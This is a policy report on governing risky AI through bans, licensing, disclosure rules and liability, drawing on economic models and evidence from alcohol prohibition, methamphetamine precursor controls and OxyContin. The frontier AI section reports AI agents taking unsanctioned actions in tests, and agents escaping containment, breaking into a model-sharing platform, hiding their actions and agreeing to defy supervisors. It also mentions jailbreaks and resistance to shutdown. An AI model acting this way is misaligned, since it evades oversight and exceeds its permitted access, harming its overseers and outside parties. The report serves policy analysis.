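# Product bans versus disclosure and licensing as tools for governing risky AI capabilities

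## Four ways to govern a risky product

A government has four main legal tools for controlling a product that can kill, injure or ruin people. It can ban the product, license it, require the maker to disclose facts about it, or leave it on sale and let courts make the maker pay for the harm. Most countries use all four, often on the same activity. Road safety, for example, involves driving licences, published crash-test ratings, lawsuits over defective brakes and bans on some vehicles.

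Artificial intelligence has reopened the choice among these tools. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions for the most dangerous AI uses and behaviours. More than 200 prominent people signed, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. A year later two members of the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill to outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks. Others would rather license the strongest systems, require developers to publish what they know about the risks, or rely on the courts.

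### Before sale, at sale, after harm

A ban makes a product, capability or use illegal for everyone, or for everyone outside a narrow exemption. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority approves the person, firm or product. A disclosure rule lets a maker sell a product but requires it to publish facts about the product or report them to an authority. Liability is a duty, enforced by courts, to pay for harm after it has happened. Licensing, disclosure and liability are lighter than a ban because each leaves a legal way to bring the product to market.

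| Tool | When it acts | Who must hold the information | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Before any sale | Lawmakers, when they write the rule | The state: that the accused made, sold or used the forbidden thing |
| Licensing | Before this maker's first sale | The applicant, and an authority able to judge the application | The applicant: that the product is safe enough |
| Disclosure rule | At sale, and later through reports | The maker, who must share it, and buyers, who must use it | The state: that a statement is missing or false |
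| Liability | After harm | The maker, who must foresee the risk; later the victim and the court | The victim: that the product caused the injury and, under some rules, that the maker was careless |

The earlier a rule applies, the more regulators have to rely on prediction. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the Collingridge dilemma. Officials can steer a technology early on, when they don't yet know its effects, but by the time they do, it is established and hard to change.

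To see how the four approaches differ, suppose a firm develops a battery-powered laser torch for home workshops. It strips rust and cuts thin steel, and hobbyists love it. It can also blind a passer-by from across the street and open a padlock in seconds.

Under a ban, parliament makes it a crime to sell or own the torch, with an exemption for registered metalworking shops, so careful hobbyists lose it as well as burglars. Lawmakers have to weigh the hobbyists' interests against the risk to passers-by once, in advance, and perhaps with little evidence. After that the law is easy to apply, because a prosecutor only has to prove that someone sold or owned a laser torch, not that it hurt anyone.

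Under licensing, the firm may not sell the torch until a safety authority approves it. The firm pays for the tests and hands over the results, and the authority needs engineers good enough to notice what the tests missed. If the evidence is inconclusive, the firm cannot sell the torch. The authority can also attach conditions, such as a key lock or a training certificate for buyers.

With only a disclosure rule, the torch goes on sale at once, even if its safety is in doubt. The box must give the beam's power and the distance at which it can damage an eye, and the firm must report every eye injury to the authority within two weeks. The rule helps a buyer who reads the box, but it does much less for a passer-by, who never saw the box and did not choose the risk.

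Under liability alone, no official checks the torch before it goes on sale. Suppose a cyclist loses the sight of one eye and sues. The cyclist has to show that this torch did the damage, which may be hard if the beam came from an unknown window. Under a negligence rule, the cyclist must also show that the firm took too little care, for example by leaving out a cheap automatic shut-off. Under strict liability, the firm pays whether or not it was careful. Faure, Visscher and Weber point out in *Smart Instrument Mixes to Deal with Legal but Unhealthy Products and Services* that a judge decides how much care is enough under negligence, while the producer decides under strict liability. They add that liability can prevent harm even when nobody sues, because a firm that fears a lawsuit will fit the shut-off before selling the torch. How strong that fear is depends on whether victims sue and whether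 firms can pay.

Lawmakers can also shift the burden of proof while keeping the same tool. The EU's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022 and withdrawn in 2025, would have given people suing over high-risk AI systems access to the provider's documents. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recounts that if the provider refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care unless the provider proved otherwise.

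### Where the lines blur

A rule's name doesn't reliably show how it works. The torch ban exempts registered metalworking shops, and if any shop can register by filling in a form, the ban is in practice a mild licensing scheme.

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has prohibited "nudification" systems, AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, providers may not place AI systems on the EU market unless these have adequate technical safeguards against such images. This bans apps built to undress people in photographs outright, but for a general image generator it works as a condition of sale. Unlike a licence, the condition doesn't require an authority to approve the safeguards beforehand. The provider judges whether they are adequate and finds out later if a regulator disagrees. The provisional deal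 of May 2026 required "reasonable safety measures", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), which is close to the language of a negligence suit. Conditions of this kind are normal in the EU. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, classed 90 percent of the EU prohibitions they collected as conditional.

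Licensing can turn into a ban just as easily. If the authority approved only laser torches that could not harm an eye at any distance, no firm would get a licence. A delay in setting up the licensing system can have the same effect. Besides their permanent ban on superintelligence, Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal body is running and has set up rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would face a ban for as long as the agency takes to hire staff and write rules, and something like licensing after that.

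Similar licensing laws can produce different results. A paper hosted by the UK government describes two hypothetical states with similar licence conditions and procedures. In one, independent judges enforce fair process, while in the other, officials impose their decision. The torch maker might get a reasoned answer in the first state and none in the second.

### Frontier AI and its dual-use abilities

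A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, unlike a program that only reads X-rays or only plays chess. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time, so a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary in two years. Legislators who need a fixed threshold often base it on the amount of computation used in training. Schwab and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, which classes a model as frontier if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act, which presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵.

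Models also differ in how they reach users. Many developers keep a model on their own servers, where they can refuse requests or cut off a customer. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then copy, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

As of December 2026, frontier models write and run software, answer expert questions across the sciences and work as agents, pursuing a goal through many steps with computer tools and little supervision. Schwab and colleagues name three risks that have come with recent generations: meaningful help towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two frontier developers each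 described agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise, which led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions.

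Several of these abilities are dual-use, meaning they have both lawful and seriously harmful uses. A model that can find a hole in a hospital's network is useful to both an attacker and the hospital's own engineers, and knowledge of how viruses spread is useful to both vaccine laboratories and weapons makers. Developers cannot simply leave the dangerous part out. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of the guarantees states might give one another about powerful AI, explains that such abilities may emerge as a by-product of general improvement, so a developer who wanted to guarantee their absence would have to remove or suppress them. Doing this broadly could also stop AI from helping with beneficial research. Developers can instead leave the ability in and train the model to refuse harmful requests, but making refusal reliable remains an unsolved technical problem.

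### Banning a capability, a use or an outcome

Schwab and colleagues sort AI bans by whether they cover capabilities, uses or outcomes. A capability ban covers what a system can do, regardless of how anyone uses it. For the laser torch, this would be a limit on beam power. A use ban covers a particular application, regardless of how capable the system is, such as a rule against pointing the torch at people. An outcome ban covers a harmful result, regardless of design or intent, such as a rule against blinding anyone.

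The superintelligence bill contains a capability ban, which covers any system that exhibits, or that someone could easily modify to exhibit, abilities matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Since the offence is complete as soon as the system exists, enforcement has to come early, through testing. The bill would have a federal agency monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life. Advocates of red lines want developers to show before deployment that their systems will not cross a forbidden line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* compares this to nuclear power, where operators must demonstrate extraordinarily low failure probabilities before a plant starts up. That makes the red line a kind of licence with a very high bar. The same essay concedes that developers of current large language models "probably"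 cannot meet it. The models' inner workings are opaque, and people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the safety training. Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but when a test fails to bring one out, a cleverer prompt might still have succeeded.

A use ban prohibits particular uses of a product, such as using AI for mass surveillance of public spaces. The software may still be capable of this, but a police force or company that uses it that way commits an offence. Enforcement therefore targets conduct, through complaints, inspections and prosecutions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends policing conduct as the main way to deal with illegal acts that AI makes possible, since most of them are already crimes. But it objects to relying on policing alone, because taxpayers would then bear the whole cost of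 the risks that developers create.

An outcome ban might forbid AI systems from disabling a hospital's network, whether at an attacker's direction or by accident during another task. Officials can enforce the ban only if they learn that the failure happened and that an AI system caused it, so enforcement depends on incident reports, followed by fines or lawsuits. The regulator does not have to test for every dangerous ability in advance. However, enforcement comes only after the harm has occurred, so it is little use when the harm cannot be undone.

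Governments have mostly chosen to ban particular uses of AI. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI across nineteen countries and the EU, of which 90 targeted a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use bans were binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. None of the 127 defined a capability threshold at which it takes effect, so testers have no threshold to measure against, and 56 percent did not specify who would detect a breach. The count includes guidance and unpassed bills but excludes military rules, the United States and China. It covers only the texts of the prohibitions, so it cannot show how often they are enforced.

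### Four older fields and two questions

AI bans are too new to have much of a record, so most of the evidence on how bans perform comes from other products. Four fields are especially useful:

- Drugs, from alcohol to painkillers, show the importance of substitutes, the things users turn to when a product disappears, which may be safer or more dangerous than the original.
- Gambling machines allow a comparison between removing a machine, limiting it and putting a warning on it.
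- Chemicals raise the dual-use problem in physical form, since the same substance can go into a fertiliser or a bomb. Some also have a choke point, a step in supply that few firms control, so that controlling it controls what follows.
- Encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, is the nearest relative of the open-weight model, because anyone who holds a copy of the software can make another.

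None of these fits AI perfectly. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on oversight of frontier AI, observes that governments designed the older mechanisms for slower-moving technologies within one country, and for risks they could describe in advance and mostly reverse.

In each field, whether a ban was justified is a separate question from whether it worked. A ban was justified if, on what lawmakers knew at the time, the harm it could prevent outweighed the lawful benefits it destroyed, and no lighter rule would have prevented nearly as much harm with less loss of those benefits. It worked if there was less harm than there would have been without it, after counting the harm that substitutes caused. A ban on laser torches might be justified by the danger to eyesight and still fail because people build their own. Or it might remove the torches and prevent many eye injuries, while burglars go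 back to using bolt cutters.

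## How economists compare a ban with a lighter rule

Economists have compared these tools since the 1970s, mostly by working out how a profit-seeking firm would respond to each one and what mistakes a regulator would make in setting it. Their models are simpler than any real market, but they show which facts the choice depends on, and those facts can often be checked.

### Courts or regulators

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) lists four facts that matter when choosing between making firms pay for accidents and telling them in advance how to behave: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

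Liability often has an advantage because the maker of the laser torch knows its product better than an official does. It can also cost less to run, since courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit careful firms too. But a firm with little money, or little chance of being sued, has much less reason to be careful. Suppose one bad accident with the torch could do $10 million of damage, the firm owns only $2 million, and victims would manage to sue half the time. The firm then expects to pay $1 million for an accident that costs society $10 million. A better shut-off would cost $150,000 and make the accident two percentage points less likely. That saves society an expected $200,000 but saves the firm only $20,000, so the firm leaves it out.

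*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models how liability and regulation affect the care firms take. If a firm spends x on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm, society wants the x that minimises x + p(x)h. Under liability alone, the firm minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that a victim sues, y is the value of the firm's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. A regulator can require more care whatever q and y are. But the regulator in the model cannot tell risky firms from safe ones, so it has to set one standard for all. The best single standard suits a firm of average risk, so safer firms spend too much on care and riskier firms too little.

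Shavell concluded that governments should usually use both safety standards and liability. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier firms to exceed it. Liability adds nothing to the standard if lawsuits are very unlikely or firms are very poor. Liability alone is best if every victim would sue and every firm could pay.

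A ban is the most extreme form of a single standard, because it stops careful firms as well as careless ones. It is least wasteful when all firms pose about the same danger. For frontier AI, the facts Shavell considers favor different policies. A developer knows far more about its own model than a ministry does, which favors liability, but the worst accidents could cost more than the developer owns, which favors regulation.

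Liability can also discourage useful products before anyone sues. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo showing that implant patenting fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability law.

### Fixing the price or fixing the amount

Liability works rather like a price, since the firm may carry on but pays more as it does more harm. A tax on each torch would have a similar effect. A ban instead sets the quantity at zero.

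Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, a paper from 1974, asked when a planner should name a price and when an amount. If the planner knew everything, it would make no difference, because each price leads to one amount. Suppose, though, that the planner is unsure what it costs firms to cut pollution. With a tax, the firms' costs settle how much they cut, so the planner may get dirtier air than intended. With a fixed limit the air is as clean as the planner ordered, but the bill may be far higher than it was worth. Weitzman wrote the advantage of the price over the limit as

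Δ = σ²B″ / 2C″² + σ² / 2C″

Here σ² measures the planner's uncertainty about the cost of one more unit of clean air, and C″ is how fast that cost rises. B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because an extra unit is worth less when the air is already clean. If σ² = 4, C″ = 1 and B″ = −3, then Δ = −6 + 2 = −4, and the limit is better. If B″ is −0.5 instead, then Δ = −1 + 2 = 1, and the price is better.

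A limit is the better choice when the damage from missing the target rises faster than the cost of meeting it. Weitzman's extreme example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering pilots a fee would be an efficient way to hire them, but too few might turn up, so it is better to order the planes to fly.

The argument supports a fixed limit, though not always a limit of zero. Zero is right only if even the first unit does too much damage, as one release of a deadly virus might. Weitzman also found that the case for prices is stronger when there are many independent producers, because a price leaves most of the work to those who can do it cheaply. That advantage would be smaller with a few AI developers using similar methods.

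### Breaches that are easy to see

A tax or a limit works only if somebody enforces it. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) recounts Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer's 2001 argument that finding banned goods is itself evidence of a crime, while an inspector who finds taxed goods still has to prove that nobody paid the tax on them.

Suppose a conviction is worth $1,000 to an inspector's office, and proving a case in court costs $300. If torches are illegal, a neighbour who sees one can report it, and the office will prosecute. If torches are legal but taxed, seeing one doesn't show that anyone has evaded the tax, so the neighbour has nothing to report. The inspector would have to spend $900 checking a shop's accounts before spending the $300 in court, and the $1,200 total is more than the conviction is worth. The office therefore doesn't check, and shops soon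 stop paying the tax. The ban is cruder because it also stops hobbyists whose pleasure outweighs the danger they cause, but officials enforce it.

Weitzman similarly observed that it is nearly impossible to measure how much poison seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but easy to check whether the mine has installed the right equipment.

A ban loses its enforcement advantage when nobody can see the breach. A neighbour, for example, cannot tell what software is running on a laptop. A vague ban doesn't make an inspector's job easy either.

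### What a ban does to the price

Bans on sale also work through price. Sellers who risk prison and the loss of their stock charge more, and some buyers stop buying. How many stop depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount bought when the price rises by one percent.

If a ban doubles the price and the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, people buy 2^−0.5 = 0.71 times as much, a fall of 29 percent. Each unit costs twice as much, so total spending is 2 × 0.71 = 1.41 times what it was, a rise of 41 percent. If the elasticity is −2, people buy 2^−2 = 0.25 times as much, so use falls by 75 percent and spending halves.

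Becker and his co-authors focus on what buyers spend because, in a competitive market, it roughly equals what sellers spend on making, hiding, moving and replacing the goods. If buyers cut back only a little when prices rise, tougher enforcement therefore draws more labour and money into crime, even though use falls. Becker and his colleagues put the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs at about −0.5, though estimates vary widely, and expect people to respond more strongly to price in the long run when a good is addictive.

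When the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, they calculate, enforcement is worthwhile only if a dose does other people more than twice as much harm as it is worth to the user. When enforcement removes one dose, the user loses something worth its price, and the costs of the illegal trade rise by the same amount. The harm avoided has to cover both, before counting any spending on police or prisons. At −2, each dose removed saves the trade half its price, so harm equal to half the price is enough to justify some enforcement. Elasticity depends largely on substitutes, and buyers resist a ban much less when they have a good legal alternative.

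Becker and colleagues would rather legalise the product and tax it. The government sets the tax slightly below what enforcing a ban would have added to sellers' costs, and punishes anyone who sells untaxed goods. Legal sellers can then undercut the smugglers, who leave the trade. Users still face a high price, while the state spends less on enforcement and collects revenue. A higher tax could even reduce use by more than the best possible ban would.

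Their proof assumes that outlawing a good does not by itself reduce demand for it much, though they concede that the evidence is unclear. It also assumes that the state can find and punish untaxed sellers. Glaeser and Shleifer's argument applies here, because an untaxed dose looks exactly like a taxed one. Whether a tax beats a ban on a particular product therefore depends a good deal on how easily an inspector can tell legal goods from illegal ones.

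### One test for both sides of the ledger

None of these economists proposed the test that follows, which combines their arguments. A ban beats a lighter rule when

extra harm prevented > extra lawful benefit lost + extra enforcement cost + harm from substitutes

Economists compare each effect of a ban with what would happen under the lighter rule, not under no rule. Comparing a ban with no rule makes it look better than it is, because a licence or a lawsuit would have prevented some of the harm anyway.

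In the laser torch example, with invented figures, 400 torches a year still reach people who misuse them under licensing, and each does $100,000 of damage. A ban would cost hobbyists $12 million a year more in lost use than licensing does, and policing it would cost another $3 million. Some hobbyists would build cruder torches at home and do $5 million of damage. To break even, the ban therefore has to prevent $20 million of harm a year, which means keeping half of the 400 torches from people who would misuse them.

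| | Ban that stops most misusers | Ban that stops few |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers who still get a torch | 100 | 350 |
| Extra harm prevented | $30 million | $5 million |
| Lawful benefit lost | $12 million | $12 million |
| Enforcement | $3 million | $3 million |
| Harm from substitutes | $5 million | $5 million |
| Net result | $10 million gain | $15 million loss |

The two columns differ only in the number of misusers stopped. Law-abiding hobbyists give up their torches in both, so they lose just as much even if the ban stops no misusers. The ban's benefit depends entirely on stopping misusers, who are the people least inclined to obey it.

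A ban can also reach fewer of those people than licensing did. Licensed shops keep records and can lose their licences, whereas a ban shifts the trade to sellers who have neither records nor licences. Becker and colleagues note that under alcohol prohibition in the United States, most legal producers left the business, and firms better at evading or bribing the police replaced them.

### Harm that nobody can undo

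The test compares harms and benefits as if they all occurred at once. In practice, a government can often allow a product, monitor its effects, and reverse its decision. This makes early mistakes less harmful, but only if the government can still withdraw the product.

A hypothetical product has a four-in-five chance of being safe. If it is safe, it brings $10 million of benefit in its first year and $90 million after that. If it is dangerous but officials can withdraw it after a year, the loss is $20 million. Launching at once is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = $76 million on average. If testers first spend a year finding out whether the product is safe, and it launches only if it is, the average is 0.8 × 90 = $72 million, so launching at once is better.

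Now suppose nobody can withdraw the product, and the damage goes on until it reaches $200 million. Launching at once is worth 80 − 40 = $40 million, and waiting is still worth $72 million. A temporary ban is now clearly better, even though the chance of danger has not changed. A model that stays on its developer's servers resembles the product that can be withdrawn, provided its harm stops when access does, while an open-weight model resembles the one that can't. Irreversibility also affects the choice between taxes and limits. Baldursson et al. (2004) added it to Weitzman's problem and reached different conclusions from the simpler model.

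The usual reply is that delay can do permanent damage too. A patient who dies while officials hold back a treatment cannot benefit from it later. This doesn't cancel the argument for waiting, but it raises the estimate of what waiting loses. In the example, if the lost first year were worth more than $50 million instead of $10 million, launching at once would be the better choice even though nobody could withdraw the product.

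Waiting also makes sense only if testers learn something in the meantime. If they know no more after a year, the government faces the same risk but has lost a year's benefit, so launching then is worth 72 − 40 = $32 million, less than launching at the start.

### Models built for AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents the best-known model of this kind for AI. In the model, each of many sectors in an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, and if it does, some sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. A sector should switch only when its gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the current chance of disaster and the chance of being unable to switch back.

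People become more confident that a technology is safe as time passes without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous and assume that, if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years, the chance falls to about 8 percent. They also assume that half the sectors would get stuck with the technology after a disaster and that yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and in almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

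If damage grows with capability, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because it does more harm if it goes wrong. A short delay also matters less, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. When the possible damage is small, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

Without regulation, firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation on social media, which could be profitable for the platforms and disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems, but a single tax on every sector cannot change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that where separate taxes are impractical, the government can still do better than leaving firms alone by barring the technology from the most dangerous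 sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. In this report's terms, that is a use ban with an end date. Their model does not directly support a permanent ban on a capability, because every sector eventually adopts the technology as long as no disaster comes.

Acemoglu and Lensman warn that nobody knows the true values of their model's inputs, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations. Gans disputes the model's assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* explains his argument that harms such as disruption to schools or the loss of jobs show up only in real use. If so, a pause would teach little, and faster adoption would bring both the benefits and the warnings sooner. Gans accepts that this works only if society can act on the warnings, so his case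 weakens when a release is irreversible. His argument is strongest for effects on schools and jobs, and weaker for help with weapons or hacking, which testers can at least look for before release.

Testing is central to the work of João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, who have changed their recommendation as they revised their model. Their 2023 paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that neither official approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone. If testing was cheap, combining it with liability came close to the best result, even when developers could not pay for all the harm. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI*, a summary of that early work, lists bans on "risky" applications among the measures unlikely to succeed by themselves.

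Since 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues have favoured a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or must go through limited trials, such as beta testing with a restricted group of users or red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The regulator then uses the trial results to decide whether to release the algorithm or withdraw it. They kept this rule in the May 2026 version of their paper, where it achieves the best possible outcome. A tax equal to the expected harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each of them believes.

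This is close to licensing, with a ban on each product that fails its trial. It also partly answers Gans, since a beta test is real use on a small scale. But the regulator has to be able to end the trial, which it couldn't do if the developer ran the trial by publishing the model's weights.

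## Alcohol, painkillers and new drugs

Alcohol and other drugs are a good source of the numbers required for the economists' test, because millions of people have used them, and hospitals, coroners and police counted casualties before and after the law changed.

When a government bans a popular drug, legal sellers close, so supply falls and the price rises. Some customers give up, and the rest buy from illegal sellers. Those sellers can't take a rival or a bad debtor to court, so some settle disputes with violence. No inspector checks their goods, and buyers often can't tell how strong a dose is. Because the main expense of an illegal trade is avoiding the police, sellers also prefer stronger drugs, which take up less space and are easier to hide. Whisky at 40 percent, for example, holds eight times as much alcohol as the same volume of beer at 5 percent. Opponents of drug bans call this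 shift towards stronger forms the iron law of prohibition.

If a ban leads fewer people to use a drug, that lowers harm, but each remaining user may run a greater risk. Whether the ban reduces harm overall depends on which effect is larger.

### Alcohol in the United States

National Prohibition lasted from January 1920 to December 1933. The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution outlawed the manufacture, transport and sale of "intoxicating liquors". Congress set the limit at 0.5 percent alcohol, which shocked brewers who had expected beer of moderate strength to stay legal. Americans could still drink their own stocks at home, and the law made exceptions for religious and medical use.

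The legal supply of alcohol collapsed under Prohibition. In *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006), the historian J. S. Blocker counts 1,300 American breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later. The number of legal retailers fell by 90 percent. According to *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of the ban, the price of beer rose by more than 700 percent and that of spirits by 270 percent, so beer more than doubled in price relative to spirits.

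Drinkers' choice of drink, at least, changed as the iron law predicts. Beer drinking dropped sharply, while spirits reversed a decline that had lasted three-quarters of a century. The Cato Institute says Americans drank more spirits in total than before the ban, but Blocker writes that the volume never regained its earlier level.

Nobody recorded how much Americans drank during Prohibition, because illegal sellers paid no tax and kept no public accounts. Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated it from statistics on alcohol-related deaths, mental illness and crime. By their estimate, drinking fell at first to about 30 percent of its level before the ban, then rose over several years to 60 or 70 percent. Drinking was about the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban.

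Other researchers have reached quite different answers, partly because they use different evidence. Many use deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes. These deaths can fall soon after people drink less but take years to rise when people drink more, so they may hide a rebound in drinking.

Comparing cirrhosis deaths in the 1920s with those in 1910 credits national Prohibition with a decline that began before 1920. Many states had already gone dry by then, and the federal government had restricted alcohol during the First World War. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that state bans had little effect on cirrhosis and suggested that the earlier federal measures may explain part of the fall.

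The date of a state's alcohol ban can also be misleading, because enforcement might have begun in a different year and many counties might already have been dry. *Did Early Twentieth‐Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?* (Law and Marks, 2020) corrected for both problems in state laws from 1900 to 1920. It combined deaths from alcohol-related disease with deaths from alcohol-related bad decisions, and found that the bans significantly reduced mortality.

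The economy also makes it hard to measure Prohibition's effect on drinking. Boston University's *The 100th Anniversary of Prohibition Reminds Us That Bans Rarely Work* points to the severe recession of 1920 and 1921. People with less money would have drunk less anyway, and could afford illegal liquor again when the economy recovered. The Great Depression raises the same difficulty for the end of Prohibition. Blocker reports that after repeal, when tax records resumed, Americans drank 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol per person each year, less than half the level before Prohibition. Some of that drop must come from poverty. However, drinking stayed below its old peak through the prosperous 1950s and 1960s and passed it only in the early 1970s, which is hard to attribute to the Depression.

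In the most sceptical estimate, *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) concluded that the ban had a modest effect and may even have increased drinking. Perhaps drinkers did not respond much to price, the ban made alcohol more attractive, or illegal sellers evaded taxes and rules so cheaply that prices barely rose. The last explanation fits poorly with the beer and spirits prices above. On balance, the evidence supports a large early fall in drinking and a smaller lasting one, but it is quite uncertain how much of either the federal law caused.

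Murder is harder still to assess, because a ban should reduce fatal brawls by cutting drinking but increase killings among illegal sellers. A state might also go dry because its murder rate was rising, which would make the law look like the cause. Livingston (2016), in *Murder and the black market*, avoided this second problem by studying large cities from 1911 to 1929. Most big cities opposed Prohibition, and state or national lawmakers forced it on them. Of the 64 cities in an early draft of the paper, only Cambridge and Fall River in Massachusetts had voted to go dry during the 1910s. Livingston found that homicides fell as soon as a state began to enforce its ban, but that after three years the law had no measurable effect.

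We would expect that pattern if drinking fell quickly and a violent trade grew more slowly. In the draft, Livingston calculated that there were more murders for each arrest for drunkenness under Prohibition than before it, so a city had to cut those arrests by at least a third before its murder rate fell, which some cities did. Emily Owens, an economist who compared states, also found signs of more market violence and less drunken violence. In *Evidence from prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market may lead to a decline in violence*, a 2014 article on the LSE's website, she wrote that the relative increase was largest in northern, urban states with many foreign-born residents.

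Repeal is not good evidence that the ban failed to reduce drinking. In 1928, when the crime and corruption under Prohibition were already familiar, voters elected Herbert Hoover, who supported it. Blocker argues that the Depression changed their minds, because a legal liquor trade promised jobs and tax revenue. Federal revenue from spirits had dropped from $365 million in 1919 to less than $13 million in 1929.

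The heaviest drinkers benefited least. They could still find liquor if they wanted it badly enough, but those who wanted to stop had fewer places to get help, because asylums for alcoholics had closed and self-help societies had declined.

### Cutting off an ingredient

Prohibition tried to stop the sale of alcohol everywhere at once. In mid-1995 the US government tried to restrict methamphetamine at a choke point by shutting down suppliers of the chemicals needed to make it, because a few suppliers are easier to find than thousands of dealers.

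Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the result in *The War on Drugs*. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, treatment admissions by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people arrested by 55 percent. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation because the changes came quickly and appeared in records that hospitals, treatment clinics and police kept for their own purposes.

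Felony arrests for methamphetamine fell by half, but the researchers found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. This is some evidence against the argument that drug bans pay for themselves by reducing theft and assault.

The gains also faded. Prices were close to their old level within four months, and the main health measures within about 18 months, according to the New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*. Restricting supply helps only until buyers find other sources, as makers of the drug evidently did. The New Republic compares the episode with a heroin shortage in Australia, where geography let the police cut supply far more thoroughly than American agencies had managed.

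Purity fell, contrary to what the iron law predicts. When sellers can get both strong and weak goods, the risk of arrest favours the strong ones, but when the drug is scarce they dilute what they have. A government that cuts off an ingredient may therefore weaken the product for a while, which a ban on sales alone would not do.

Even a temporary gain may be worth having. If hospital admissions fall by half and take a year and a half to return to their earlier level, the operation has spared many people serious harm. Whether that justifies the operation depends on what it cost and how much lawful users of the chemicals lost.

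### When one kind of painkiller disappeared

OxyContin is a prescription opioid, a painkiller from the same family as heroin. Between 1999 and 2010, overdose deaths from prescription opioids in the United States nearly quadrupled. In August 2010, OxyContin's maker replaced the original tablet with one that was harder to misuse. No government had banned the old tablet, and patients could still get the medicine, but for people who misused it, the change was much like a ban on the form they wanted.

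*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began climbing the next month. Heroin deaths rose more in areas where people already had more access to heroin and opioids. Combined deaths from opioids and heroin did not fall, because each opioid death that the reformulated tablet prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

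Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states instead. Those with the most OxyContin misuse before the change had the largest increases in heroin deaths after it. This helps to rule out the possibility that heroin was simply spreading nationwide for other reasons, which would not explain why deaths rose most in those states. Alpert and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the rise in heroin deaths since 2010 to the new tablet. They found less evidence that it reduced opioid deaths overall, possibly because some users moved on to fentanyl, an even more dangerous synthetic opioid.

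States with more misuse may have differed in other ways that later encouraged heroin, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. But the timing in one study and the geography in the other support the same conclusion. Neither study settles the effect on people who might otherwise have started misusing OxyContin in later years. Any deaths avoided among them would have come much later, and could eventually make the tablet a net benefit.

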